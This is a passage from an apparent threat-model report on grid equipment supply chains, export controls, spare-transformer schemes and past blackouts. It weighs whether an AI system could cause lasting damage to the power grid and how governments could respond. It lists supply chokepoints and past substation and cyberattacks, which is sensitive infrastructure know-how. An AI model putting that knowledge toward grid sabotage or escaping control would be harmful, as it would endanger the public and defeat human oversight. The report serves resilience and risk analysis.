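Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen, a German family company, is the best-known specialist in on-load tap changers. Hitachi Energy makes them in Sweden, Huaming in China and Toshiba in Japan, and India also has makers. No reliable public figures exist for their market shares. A transformer maker can switch suppliers, but doing so late in a design can mean redrawing the connections and the tank. Some transformers don't need an on-load tap changer. Many generator step-up transformers, for example, have a simpler switch that can be operated only when the power is off, because the generator can adjust the voltage.

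### High-voltage circuit breakers

Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova also lead in high-voltage circuit breakers outside China. Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba make them in Japan, Hyosung and HD Hyundai Electric in South Korea, and Pinggao and China XD in China. India has several factories, some of them owned by the European and American groups. Public market-share figures are no better than those for tap changers. A buyer has many alternatives at most voltages but fewer at the very highest, where fewer companies have a tested design.

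### Gas turbines and their blades

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova has just over half of their combined backlog of 220 GW. This is only a rough guide to market share, because the companies may count reservations differently and the turbines on order have not yet been delivered.

Ansaldo Energia in Italy and Doosan Enerbility in South Korea also sell large turbines, and Doosan won its first American orders in 2025. Chinese companies built large turbines for years under licence from the three leaders, and China has since developed its own 300 MW design. Russia also builds large turbines, mostly older types. If the three leaders refused a buyer, the buyer could therefore still get a turbine, but would probably have fewer models to choose from. A Chinese or Russian turbine would probably also burn more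 fuel for the same power.

Blades for the hottest part of the turbine come from a few foundries. Two American companies, Howmet Aerospace and Precision Castparts, are among the main suppliers, and foundries in Europe and Japan also cast them. A turbine maker can't change foundries quickly, since its engineers must first check that the new blades will survive thousands of hours of heat and stress. The US government could therefore disrupt, but not completely stop, turbine production in other countries by restricting blade exports.

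### How many governments would have to agree

Governments can deny a product to a buyer abroad only if every government with a capable maker on its territory takes part, because otherwise the buyer can order from a maker in a country that hasn't joined. The table gives a rough count of the governments needed for each product, based on where the main factories are. It treats the European Union as one government, although its members decide on many export licences themselves.

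| Product | Governments that would have to agree | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced large gas turbines | United States, EU, Japan, South Korea | 4 |
| On-load tap changers | EU, China, Japan, India | 4 |
| Core steel | China, Japan, South Korea, EU, United States, Russia | at least 6 |
| High-voltage bushings | EU, Switzerland, United States, China, Japan, India | at least 6 |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | EU, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea, China, India, United States | at least 7 |
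| Large power transformers | China, South Korea, Türkiye, EU, Mexico, India, Japan, United States, Canada, Brazil | at least 10 |

The number for gas turbines rises to six if the buyer will accept a Chinese or Russian model. For transformers, the number is effectively lower than ten, because every transformer needs a core and bushings. Together, about six governments could block new transformers everywhere by withholding either cores or bushings, once factories had used up their stocks. Some governments' rules also apply abroad. American export rules, for example, can cover foreign products that contain American parts.

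A smaller group of governments could cause a long delay. If the United States, the EU and Japan all refused to sell gas turbines, Doosan could not quickly replace the lost supply, so the buyer might wait many years. A government can also stop a buyer on its own territory without allies, by blocking the import or forbidding the installation. The section on leverage discusses whether governments could use any of this against an AI system.

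### The April 2026 determination

On 20 April 2026 President Trump signed the *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 303 lets the federal government pay to expand industries that national defence depends on. The determination covers, among other things, transformers, high-voltage breakers, core steel, and the tools and raw materials for making them. Trump called the country's capacity to produce large grid equipment "dangerously limited". He authorised the Department of Energy to buy equipment, promise future purchases and offer finance, and he waived several of the usual conditions on such support.

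The determination places no direct requirements on companies, according to Mondaq's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*, so it doesn't force anyone to build or sell anything. Support also depends on money from Congress, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Invokes DPA Title III for Fossil Fuel and Grid Expansion*. The determination doesn't give any order priority over others, which requires a separate power under the same act.

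A federal promise to buy could still persuade a manufacturer to expand. The IEA found that some makers hesitate because they doubt that demand will last. However, ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*, from April, identified no projects or funding. President Biden made a similar determination on transformers in June 2022 (White House, *Memorandum on Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303*), but power transformers were still in short supply three years later.

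In an early follow-up in June 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) cited the determination when it requested comments on efficiency standards for distribution transformers that will take effect in 2029. It asked whether redesigning transformers to meet the standards would unfairly burden anyone. Relaxing the standards might spare manufacturers some retooling, but it would not add capacity for large units.

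A new factory would take years to add to the supply. Siemens Energy announced its North Carolina plant in 2024 and expects to start production there in early 2027. If a plant funded at the start of 2027 took as long, it would produce its first large transformers in about 2030. Adding ovens or test equipment to an existing factory could increase output sooner.

### The August 2026 order on foreign equipment

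Executive Order 14421, which Trump signed on 26 August 2026, deals with who supplies the equipment. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) has the same text under an earlier number, 14420, which some accounts still use. Trump justified the order on the grounds that foreign equipment might contain hidden means of remote access and that a trade disruption could cut off supply.

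The order is narrower than a ban on foreign equipment, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out. The Secretary of Energy must first determine that a transaction meets two conditions, which the Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) sets out:

- The equipment, or a critical component, software or service that goes with it, comes from a supplier linked to a "Covered Foreign Entity". This includes countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and others that the Secretary may add.
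- The transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorised access or supply disruption, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

The order covers substation transformers, high-voltage breakers, turbines, backup generators and the UPS units that support critical infrastructure. It excludes local distribution. Core steel is not on the list, though officials may consider other supply chain dependencies. The Secretary can also require owners to isolate or replace equipment already in service, but must first consider the effect on reliability and whether secure replacements are available.

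Much depends on rules that the Department of Energy has yet to complete, which are due around 24 December 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026). Recommendations on federal purchasing are due around 22 February 2027, and the council that oversees purchasing rules then has 90 days to consider proposing changes. An earlier order, issued in 2020, did not last long. The department issued a prohibition under it that December, and the Biden administration suspended it in 2021.

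Companies support the aim of a secure grid but object to the method. They think restrictions should depend on what equipment does, not where it comes from, and that the present approach threatens investment (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*). A transformer made of steel, copper and oil offers much less opportunity for remote interference than a networked controller. But origin matters if the worry is that a foreign government might stop exports. The order allows for both concerns, because the Secretary must assess the risk of a transaction as well as the supplier's nationality.

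Manufacturers also want to know how far to trace their supply chains. Bridget Bartol of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association told Utility Dive, a trade news site, that the order could confuse the market and that it was unclear when software would count as designed or developed by a covered entity. Jones Day's *Federal Actions Banning Foreign Grid Equipment Cause Uncertainty for Energy Infrastructure Projects* (2026) warns of possible delays for utilities and developers, who also face a federal ban on foreign power inverters.

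At first, the order can only reduce the number of available machines or leave it unchanged, because it cannot add factory capacity. It should have little direct effect on large transformers, because the United States buys most of its imports from Mexico, Europe and South Korea. The effect would be larger if the rules also excluded transformers made in those countries with Chinese parts. The Secretary can reduce the effect by issuing licences or approving suppliers in advance. Later, restrictions might encourage companies to build more factories in the United States or allied countries, but those factories would take as long to open as any others.

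## Spare transformers and reserve programmes

Until new factories open, an owner whose transformer fails can avoid the queue for a new one only by finding one that has already been built. Utilities keep some spares, and several schemes let them use each other's or draw on a shared stock. A suitable spare can cut the wait from years to weeks. Premise 3, that the equipment is slow to replace, therefore depends partly on how many spares exist and where they can be used.

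### How a spare works

*Electricity Grid* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that most of the ten utilities interviewed kept spare equipment. A "hot" spare is already running, but the grid can manage without it. A "cold" spare is kept disconnected at a substation or in a central store. Some utilities also keep old transformers that still worked when they were retired. Others plan to take a unit from a less important substation, which would leave that substation short of equipment.

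A spare transformer has to suit its new site. Its voltages must match the lines on each side, and its MVA rating must cover the load, though a smaller unit can carry part of it. Its impedance, or opposition to current, affects how it shares load with neighbouring transformers and how much current flows in a short circuit. Its windings must also be connected in a compatible way, because some arrangements shift the timing of the output voltage, and two transformers with different shifts can't feed the same lines. Finally, the unit must fit the foundation, with its bushings close enough to the conductors for a crew to connect them.

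Few large transformers share a design, so few spares meet these conditions at many sites. In Federal News Network's *Here's one step the Energy Department could execute*, Frank Rusco of the GAO said this is why a reserve of generic transformers would not work. Utilities can reduce the variety, but slowly. One utility told the GAO that it took about 15 years to complete a long-term purchase contract because even its own staff struggled to agree on specifications.

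A spare stored elsewhere has to be transported to the site where it is needed. One utility paid more than $400,000 to move a large transformer about 275 miles by road. Another had bought two custom rail cars to carry transformers, but both were under repair when the GAO visited. A spare kept beside the working unit does not need to be transported, but a storm or an attack may destroy both.

Engineers have tried to make spares that are easier to move and fit more sites. *Assessment of Large Power Transformer Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2016), a study by the consultancy ICF for the Department of Energy, describes the Recovery Transformer, or RecX, which replaces one large transformer with three smaller ones that work together. Each weighs about 62 tons, compared with 200 for a conventional unit, and the set could stand in for more than 90 per cent of the transformers in its voltage class.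 In an exercise before the RecX entered service in Texas in March 2012, crews moved, installed and energised it in less than a week. They had planned the move, so deployment in an emergency could take longer.

The Department of Energy's *R&D Efforts to Address Transformer Supply* describes another prototype, which has three settings for its lower voltage and an adjustable impedance. It is rated at up to 100 MVA, which only just makes it large by the department's definition.

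Spare switchgear is quicker to install. PJM's *Spare Equipment Philosophy for Bulk Electric System Facilities & Interfaces* puts the typical time to replace a circuit breaker at one to two weeks, and the time to get the spare to the site at a day or two. Old control wiring can complicate the job.

### Sharing schemes

The table describes four American schemes. Membership and triggers come from the GAO, and the sizes of the first and last from ICF.

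| Scheme | Who may draw on it | What triggers it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) | Members that own transmission equipment, 57 in March 2023 | An act of terrorism and a presidential declaration of emergency or grid security emergency | 71 to 105 transformers, estimated in 2006 |
| SpareConnect | Participating owners of transmission or power stations, 120 in March 2023 | An emergency or other non-routine failure | No stock of its own |
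| RESTORE | Members that own transmission equipment, 18 companies in October 2022 | A catastrophe or physical attack that cuts off customers or threatens grid stability | Not given |
| Grid Assurance | Subscribers that own transmission equipment, 31 companies in March 2023 | An event that the subscriber declares, such as an attack, earthquake, solar storm or severe weather | At least 100 transformers planned in 2016 |

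The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities, set up STEP in 2006. Each member signs a binding contract to keep spare transformers in every voltage class it uses, with the capacity based on its own estimate of what it would need after losing several important substations at once. When the trigger occurs, members must sell committed spares to a member that needs them. The seller chooses whether to charge book value or replacement cost, and the buyer also pays for transport. Regulators have approved these sales in advance, and members rehearse them every summer.

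STEP's original pool had a capacity of about 50,000 MVA. ICF reports that the pool has grown since, but its current size is covered by confidentiality agreements. By 2016, STEP's members served about 67 per cent of American electricity customers.

The manufacturers' association NEMA (2018) objected that mutual aid of this kind adds no new equipment. That is largely true of STEP, whose founding plan called for 72 to 105 transformers. Members already owned most of these and had to buy only 21 to 31, so most of the benefit came from a legal right to use each other's spares.

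If an AI system damaged the grid, officials might have to decide whether the act counted as terrorism before STEP members were obliged to share spare transformers. Members can share voluntarily in other emergencies, but they may need further approval from regulators.

SpareConnect, also from the Edison Electric Institute, is an online network through which a utility can find others with suitable equipment. They then negotiate their own terms. NERC, the body that writes North American reliability standards, ran a similar voluntary service whose database listed 178 transformers from 34 organisations in February 2016. ICF put the total across the American schemes at perhaps 300 transformers, but the same spare may be in more than one scheme, so the true number is unclear.

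Grid Assurance owns its equipment. Several large utilities and energy companies founded it to buy transformers and breakers together and store them in secure warehouses. It placed its first orders in 2019, for equipment to be ready for use by the end of that year, according to the utility AEP (2019). Each subscriber may take as many spares as it has subscribed for, according to a promotional article in T&D World. The stock is kept separate from the substations it protects, and subscribers don't have to wait for a president to act. The company planned for at least 100 transformers, but that doesn't establish how many it holds now.

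Smaller utilities have less protection. None of the cooperatives or municipal utilities that the GAO interviewed had joined a formal scheme. Some worried about the cost and paperwork, and others had never heard of the schemes. Many instead had informal agreements with neighbouring utilities, mostly for sending repair crews. *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid* (Giamo, 2026) points out that large commercial and industrial customers are also mostly left out. A data centre that owns its main transformers would normally have to rely on its own spare.

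Much less public information is available about reserves in Europe and Asia. GE Vernova offers a pool of switchgear parts that several grid operators share under multi-year contracts (GE Vernova, 2025). The company promises an engineer on site within 24 hours and parts within a few days. The pool covers particular models and does not include large transformers.

### Whether the US government has a stockpile

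The federal government does not appear to have a stockpile of large transformers for utilities to draw on. Congress asked for a plan for one in 2015. The Department of Energy replied in 2017 that it "does not recommend creation of a Federally-owned reserve" and preferred to support the industry's programmes (quoted in Canary Media's *For grid resiliency, Midwest utility joins others in sharing critical transmission equipment*). Federal agencies that run their own transmission lines may still keep spares for them, as other utilities do.

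The GAO found in 2023 that the department had no plan for giving that support. It recommended one plan to address supply shortages and another to help more utilities share equipment. The GAO still listed both recommendations as open in May 2026. Officials had discussed common specifications and were developing a website, but had set no date for the website or the sharing plan.

The Department of Energy's more recent *Strengthen Grid Reliability and Security* lists strategic reserves of large transformers as something to establish. In October 2026 the department offered $237 million, with up to $50 million for refurbishing and reusing equipment and up to $187 million for American-made materials and components (*Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity*, 2026). Refurbishment could produce some spares, but the announcement includes no money for a reserve.

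Utilities and manufacturers told the GAO that orders for a federal stockpile would compete with other buyers for factory slots and make them wait longer. The stockpile would also need many types of transformer, several secure storage sites, and rules for choosing between utilities after a disaster. Some smaller utilities preferred a federal fleet of mobile substations, which travel on trailers and could supply power until a permanent replacement arrived. These substations may differ a lot from the large transformers they would temporarily replace.

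The National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), written by executives and officials who advise the president, recommends a "virtual reserve" to deal with competing orders. The government would promise to buy transformers when American factories were using less than a set share of their capacity. It would store them in several places and release them when waits became too long. Peter Ferrell of the manufacturers' association told Utility Dive that this was mainly an economic tool to give makers the confidence to expand.

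Under the council's design, the government would buy nothing while factories are full. This avoids taking factory slots from other buyers, but the reserve would do little in the current shortage because it would stay empty until demand fell. In April, *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (Offutt 2026), a report from Congress's research service, listed a version for smaller transformers among its options.

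Dan Giamo of the Climate Leadership Council proposes a reserve that would start buying sooner. The Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, would finance an independent company to store equipment and manufacturing materials. Utilities, power producers, data centres and manufacturers would help choose the stock and pay a fee for guaranteed access. They could draw on it after a disaster, an attack or a foreign export ban, or for ordinary work if they replaced what they took, which would keep the stock from becoming obsolete. Giamo thinks the bank could do this under existing law with no new money from Congress.

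Giamo's proposed reserve is modelled on Project Vault, a $12 billion minerals reserve that the Trump administration announced in February 2026. The proposed reserve would serve buyers whom the present schemes leave out, but its initial purchases would still compete with other buyers' orders.

### How many spares a pool needs

A simple calculation gives the size of a pool that can handle ordinary failures. Suppose utilities have *n* transformers similar enough to share spares. A fraction *f* fail without warning each year, and a new unit takes *T* years to arrive. If the owners order a replacement whenever they use a spare, then at any time they will have, on average:

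expected failures while waiting = n × f × T

If 0.5 per cent of 1,000 transformers fail each year and a replacement takes 2.5 years to arrive, an average of 12.5 will fail during that wait (1,000 × 0.005 × 2.5). The wait is close to the 2025 average for power transformers, but the failure rate is illustrative.

A pool of 12 would be too small almost half the time, because the actual number varies around the average. If failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, the number follows a Poisson distribution. With λ for the expected number, the probability of exactly *k* failures is:

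P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Adding the probabilities for 0 to 18 failures gives 94.8 per cent. Including 19 raises the total to 96.9 per cent, so a pool of 19 is the smallest that suffices at least 95 per cent of the time. A longer wait calls for more spares even if transformers fail no more often:

| Wait for a new transformer | Expected failures while waiting | Spares needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
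| 1 year | 5 | 9 |
| 2.5 years | 12.5 | 19 |
| 4 years | 20 | 28 |

If the failure rate were 1 per cent, the pool would need 33 spares for a wait of 2.5 years. The rate could be even higher in an old fleet. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council cites a 2020 estimate that the average large transformer in service was 38 years old. On Yao and Dvorkin's optimistic lifetime curve, nearly 4 per cent of transformers that age reach end of life within a year. Owners can foresee some of these losses and order replacements early, so spares only have to cover the rest.

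Sharing reduces the number of spares needed. A utility with ten of these transformers has a 12 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2.5 years, so it needs one spare for a 95 per cent chance of having enough. A hundred such utilities would need 100 spares if each kept its own, but a shared pool would need only 19. The pool would need more if the transformers were not interchangeable. If the 1,000 transformers were split evenly into ten types, each type would need three spares to meet the same target, or 30 in all, and the chance that every type had enough would still be only about two-thirds.

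In practice, planners consider more factors. PJM looks at the condition of its members' transformers, the chance of storms, and how a failure would affect costs and reliability. ICF reports that this method had led to the purchase of seven spares by May 2014.

### When many transformers fail together

It is fair to assume that transformers fail independently when the cause is worn insulation or a manufacturing flaw in one unit. The assumption does not hold for an earthquake, a hurricane or a coordinated attack, which can damage many transformers at once.

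The error can be large. In the example with 12.5 expected failures, the formula puts the chance of 30 or more within 2.5 years at about 1 in 50,000. If an event capable of destroying 30 transformers happens once in 50 years on average, again an illustrative figure, the chance of one within 2.5 years is about 5 per cent, more than two thousand times as high.

Raising the average to include these events would still leave most of the damaged sites without a spare. Thirty losses every 50 years add only 0.6 to the five ordinary failures expected each year. Over 2.5 years, the expected number rises from 12.5 to 14, and the formula then gives 20 spares, one more than before. On a typical day, ordinary failures would already have used 12 or 13 of these. The remaining seven or eight would leave 22 or 23 of the 30 damaged sites with nothing from the pool.

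Thirty urgent orders reaching the factories at once would probably lengthen the wait unless the government gave them priority. NEMA warns that the same event could destroy spares that utilities keep on site. Installation crews and heavy trailers would also be in short supply. Foreign donors might send equipment, as they have to Ukraine, but it would have to suit the local grid.

To protect against such an event, a planner has to choose the size of loss to prepare for and hold enough matching spares beyond those kept for ordinary failures. Grid Assurance expected to pay $2 million to $10 million per transformer, so 30 more would cost $60 million to $300 million before storage and upkeep. The total would be higher if the planner couldn't predict which types would be lost. The purchases would also take years at present lead times, so a government that waited for a warning would probably start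 too late.

Existing reserves give substantial protection against accidents, at least for large utilities with common types of transformer. These utilities can often replace a failed unit in weeks, in which case premise 3 is mostly wrong. Deliberate damage to many sites could exhaust the matching spares, but even a small reserve would help, because operators could restore the most important sites first and route power around some of the others. The remaining sites would depend on repairs, borrowed equipment or new transformers. ICF concluded that the schemes' effectiveness was very hard to measure, and because so much of the stock is confidential, nobody outside the industry can say how large a loss the schemes would cover.

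## How large blackouts have happened and how power came back

Past blackouts are better evidence of how long people go without power than incomplete lists of spare equipment. In the largest blackouts, most of the equipment survived and operators restored power within hours or days. Far fewer cases involve the destruction of large transformers, but those cases are more relevant to premise 3, that the equipment is slow to replace.

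### How a blackout spreads

A cascading failure is a blackout that spreads because each disconnection overloads or destabilises the rest of the grid. Suppose three lines carry 900 MW into a region, split equally, and each can safely carry 500 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 450 MW each and nobody loses power. If a second fails, all 900 MW shifts to the last line. The wire heats up, stretches and sags, and if it comes too close to a tree, current jumps to the ground. A circuit breaker then cuts off the line, and the region loses power.

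Grid operators therefore run the system so it can survive the loss of any single line, transformer or generator. After one loss, they have to prepare for the next. In the example, they could start generators inside the region, or cut its demand to the 500 MW that one line can carry. A cascade becomes likely when operators don't notice the first loss or have no time to respond to it.

Failures can also spread through changes in the grid's frequency. All the generators on a grid turn in step, producing alternating current at 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic systems then disconnect some customers to restore the balance.

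Voltage problems can also spread a blackout. The voltage at any point depends partly on reactive power, the part of the flow that delivers no energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage or frequency leaves the range they can tolerate, and each disconnection may push the grid further out of range.

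When a grid fails, protective devices disconnect transformers and generators, which deepens the blackout but usually saves the equipment. Otherwise, too much current would burn a transformer's insulation, and a large generator running at the wrong speed could shake itself apart. Because the equipment still works, operators can restart the grid in hours or days without ordering replacements.

### Restarting a dead grid

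Most large power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems must be running before the station can generate power. A few stations can start without outside power, which engineers call a black start. Many of these are hydroelectric, since falling water turns the generator and a battery can power the controls. Some gas turbines can also black start using a battery or a diesel engine.

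A restart from such a station goes roughly as follows:

1. The station starts and sends power along a line to a larger station.
2. The larger station uses that power to start its own equipment and begins to generate.
3. Operators connect customers in small blocks, matching each block with more generation. The result is an "island", a small grid that runs by itself.
4. When the frequency, voltage and timing of two islands match, operators join them. A bigger island is steadier and can take on customers faster.

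Operators can also restore power inwards from a neighbouring grid that is still running. This is often easier, because that grid keeps the frequency and voltage steady.

Islands are fragile at first. If operators connect too much demand at once, the frequency drops, the island collapses, and they have to start again. Crews also need to talk to control rooms and power stations, often while the public telephone network is failing.

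### North America in 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began a few minutes after 4 p.m. It affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight American states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The task force's final report blamed operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power in the area served by the Ohio company FirstEnergy, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) reported. Several lines had sagged into overgrown trees that afternoon, and a software fault had disabled the alarms that would have warned the company's operators.

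Some parts of the United States were without power for two days. Parts of Ontario then had rolling blackouts for more than a week, with operators cutting off one area after another for a limited time. The grid was largely undamaged, but Ontario was short of generation because some of its nuclear reactors took days to return to service after the sudden shutdown.

### Spain and Portugal in 2025

The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost power. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated, and the grid operators' association ENTSO-E published their findings in March 2026. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* finds no single cause and describes the collapse as the first European blackout driven by excessive voltage.

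Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises how Spain's grid collapsed. In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. Some generators then reduced their output, and with it the reactive power they absorbed, so the voltage rose further. Protection systems disconnected others, some earlier than the rules allowed. Each disconnection raised the voltage again and triggered more disconnections. Spain lost over 2,500 MW of generation in about 78 seconds.

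The automatic systems that cut off customers worked as intended but couldn't stop the collapse, because engineers had designed them for a shortage of generation. Equipment that could have lowered the voltage was available, but operators had to connect it by hand and didn't have enough time. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the blackout. Adding more heavy rotating generators, whose momentum steadies the frequency, would not have been enough.

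Protective devices then cut the lines to France and Morocco. This left Spain and Portugal without outside support but kept the failure from spreading. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe, apart from a brief interruption in a small part of southwest France.

France supplied power to the first Spanish substation at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, according to the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025). Morocco also sent power to Spain. Portugal had no working neighbouring grid to draw power from, and its two black-start stations failed at first. They succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, according to an early account by ENTSO-E (2025). The first link from Spain came back at 18:36 and sped up Portugal's recovery.

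Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, just under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00, Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95 per cent of demand. Heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that people in the field considered this a masterly recovery for so large a failure.

Several parts of Spain could not restart by themselves and had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Some black-start units failed, rooftop solar panels that operators couldn't control destabilised the islands of restored grid, and telephones failed at local network companies and power stations. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years and 24 hours of backup power for communications. Spain's recovery would probably have taken longer without help from France and Morocco, so it is a poor guide to how quickly power would return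 after a failure across a whole continent.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks on electricity companies have so far caused much shorter blackouts than these accidents. On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off about 225,000 customers of three regional companies in Ukraine, according to American government investigators. Staff drove to the substations, operated the equipment by hand and restored supply within about six hours. The companies worked with reduced automation for months afterwards. A second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut roughly a fifth of Kyiv's electricity demand for a little over an hour.

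In Poland, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025, along with a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, found that grid companies had lost contact with the wind and solar farms and that some control devices were beyond repair. The farms kept generating electricity throughout, and the plant kept supplying heat.

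None of these attacks destroyed a large transformer, and in Ukraine people restored power without relying on the computers. But we can't tell from three cases how much damage a more capable attacker could do. The section on damage to the grid discusses that question, along with AI systems' hacking ability.

### Local losses of equipment

In March 2025 a fire at the North Hyde substation in west London destroyed a large transformer and closed Heathrow Airport. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, traces the fire to a bushing that had probably let in moisture and short-circuited. An oil sample in July 2018 had indicated that the bushing was about to fail. The owner, National Grid Electricity Transmission, recorded the reading but did not replace the bushing, and later put off maintenance several times.

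North Hyde had three large transformers, two in use and one on standby. When the first failed at 23:21 on 20 March, the standby unit took over immediately and nobody lost power. The fire damaged the second transformer, which shut down 28 minutes later. The standby unit was unharmed, but it shared a circuit with the second transformer and lost its supply too. This left 71,655 customers without power.

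The local network company restored power to about 42,000 of the affected customers within an hour. It then used lines from a neighbouring substation to reconnect the rest, and all its household customers had power by 12:24 the next day, less than 13 hours after the outage began. Smoke and the work needed to make the site safe caused much of the delay. Firefighters could not start on the fire until engineers finished isolating the equipment at 05:36. The undamaged transformer was supplying customers again about 26 and a half hours after the outage began.

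Heathrow had two other working grid connections, but its internal network could not switch to them quickly. Engineers reconnected it in stages and had power in every terminal by 10:56. The airport then needed safety checks, and flights resumed at 18:00. The closure disrupted more than 270,000 passenger journeys, according to the Energy Institute, a professional body. The airport stayed closed because of slow switching and safety checks, not because of a transformer shortage.

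National Grid planned to return the damaged transformer to service in summer 2025 and replace the destroyed one by early 2026. The replacement would therefore take about a year, but customers did not have to wait for it.

Two shootings at American substations had very different effects on customers. In April 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, avoided a large blackout by rerouting power, and crews repaired the substation in 27 days. In December 2022, gunfire damaged two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power. Duke Energy restored power to the last of them about four days later.

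The attack at Metcalf damaged more equipment than the one in Moore County, but the grid around Metcalf had other ways to supply its customers. Moore County had too few alternatives, so most of the area had to wait for repairs. The number of damaged transformers can also be misleading. Crews could repair the ones at Metcalf in weeks, and the wait for new ones would have mattered only if the damage had been beyond repair.

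### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine is the main modern example of sustained destruction. Russia began large missile and drone attacks on the power system in October 2022. By the following spring, 42 of the 94 most important high-voltage transformers in government-held territory were damaged or destroyed, according to the United Nations Development Programme. From March 2024 the attacks concentrated on power stations, and within a few months Ukraine lost about 9,000 MW of generating capacity, equal to about half of its peak demand in the previous winter.

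After an attack on 23 November 2022, Ukraine's nuclear stations disconnected from the grid and most of its people lost power. Engineers reconnected the stations within about two days. Electricity remained short for much of the winter, but there was no months-long nationwide blackout.

Repair crews did much of this work, often returning to sites that Russia had attacked again. They moved parts between substations, repaired the transformers they could and connected customers by other routes. Foreign governments and companies sent transformers, generators and whole sets of used equipment. Lithuania, for example, dismantled a disused power station and shipped it to Ukraine. Large transformers were among the hardest items to match to Ukraine's transmission grid, because much of it runs at 330,000 or 750,000 volts, while most of the European Union uses 400,000 and 220,000. Lithuania could help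 because its grid also has a 330,000-volt network.

Ukraine connected its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022, which allowed it to import power, but demand still often exceeded supply. When it did, the grid company cut off groups of customers in turn, while trying to keep hospitals and water pumps running. At the worst times in summer 2024, many households had no power for 12 hours or more a day. Long cuts returned in the winter of 2025–26.

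Some places went without power for much longer. Mariupol lost its electricity in early March 2022, during the Russian siege, and much of the city had none for months. Fighting and the destruction of the city's own network kept crews from restoring power, so the case provides little evidence about transformer lead times. It does show that repair depends on crews being able to reach the equipment safely.

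### Whether losing a few transformers means months of darkness

In the table of cases, "time to restore" means the time until customers had power again, which can be much shorter than the time to repair the equipment.

| Case | Cause | Who lost power | Large equipment lost | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Operator error, line maintenance, too little reactive power | Area of about 50 million people | Little | Up to 2 days in the US; rolling blackouts for over a week in parts of Ontario |
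| Ukraine, 2015 | Cyberattack | About 225,000 customers | No large transformers | About 6 hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Cyberattack | About a fifth of Kyiv's demand | No large transformers | Just over 1 hour |
| Poland, 2025 | Cyberattack | Nobody | No large transformers | No outage |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Excessive voltage | More than 50 million people | Little | About 12 hours in Portugal; 16 to 19 in Spain |
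| Metcalf, 2013 | Gunfire | No large outage | 17 transformers damaged | No large outage; repairs took 27 days |
| Moore County, 2022 | Gunfire | About 45,000 customers | Equipment at two substations | About 4 days |
| North Hyde, 2025 | Bushing failure and fire | 71,655 customers | 1 transformer destroyed, 1 damaged | Under 13 hours for households |
| Ukraine since 2022 | Missiles and drones | Millions of people, repeatedly | Dozens of large transformers and many power stations | Hours to days after most attacks; rationing for months |

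A blackout lasts only until customers get power by some route. Metcalf and North Hyde, the two sites with the most damage, had other routes available within hours. None of the local cases supports the common belief that losing a few large transformers would cause a blackout lasting months because new ones take years to arrive.

A simple example shows how much the remaining capacity matters. Suppose a region receives all its power through five transformers that can each deliver 250 MW. It needs 1,000 MW for eight hours a day and 600 MW for the other sixteen. If operators share the shortage equally by rotating the cuts, an average customer goes without power for the following time:

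hours without power = 8 × (1 − capacity ÷ 1,000) + 16 × (1 − capacity ÷ 600)

Either term counts as zero when capacity exceeds demand.

| Transformers lost | Capacity left | Hours a day without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 MW | 0 |
| 2 | 750 MW | 2 |
| 3 | 500 MW | 6.7 |
| 4 | 250 MW | 15.3 |
| 5 | 0 MW | 24 |

The region goes completely dark only if it loses all five. With three or four gone, people have some electricity every day, but factories may close and food may spoil. Real grids are less flexible, because the lines may not be able to carry power from a surviving transformer to every customer, and operators may be unable to switch small enough areas on and off. But people use less when power is scarce, and utilities can bring in generators.

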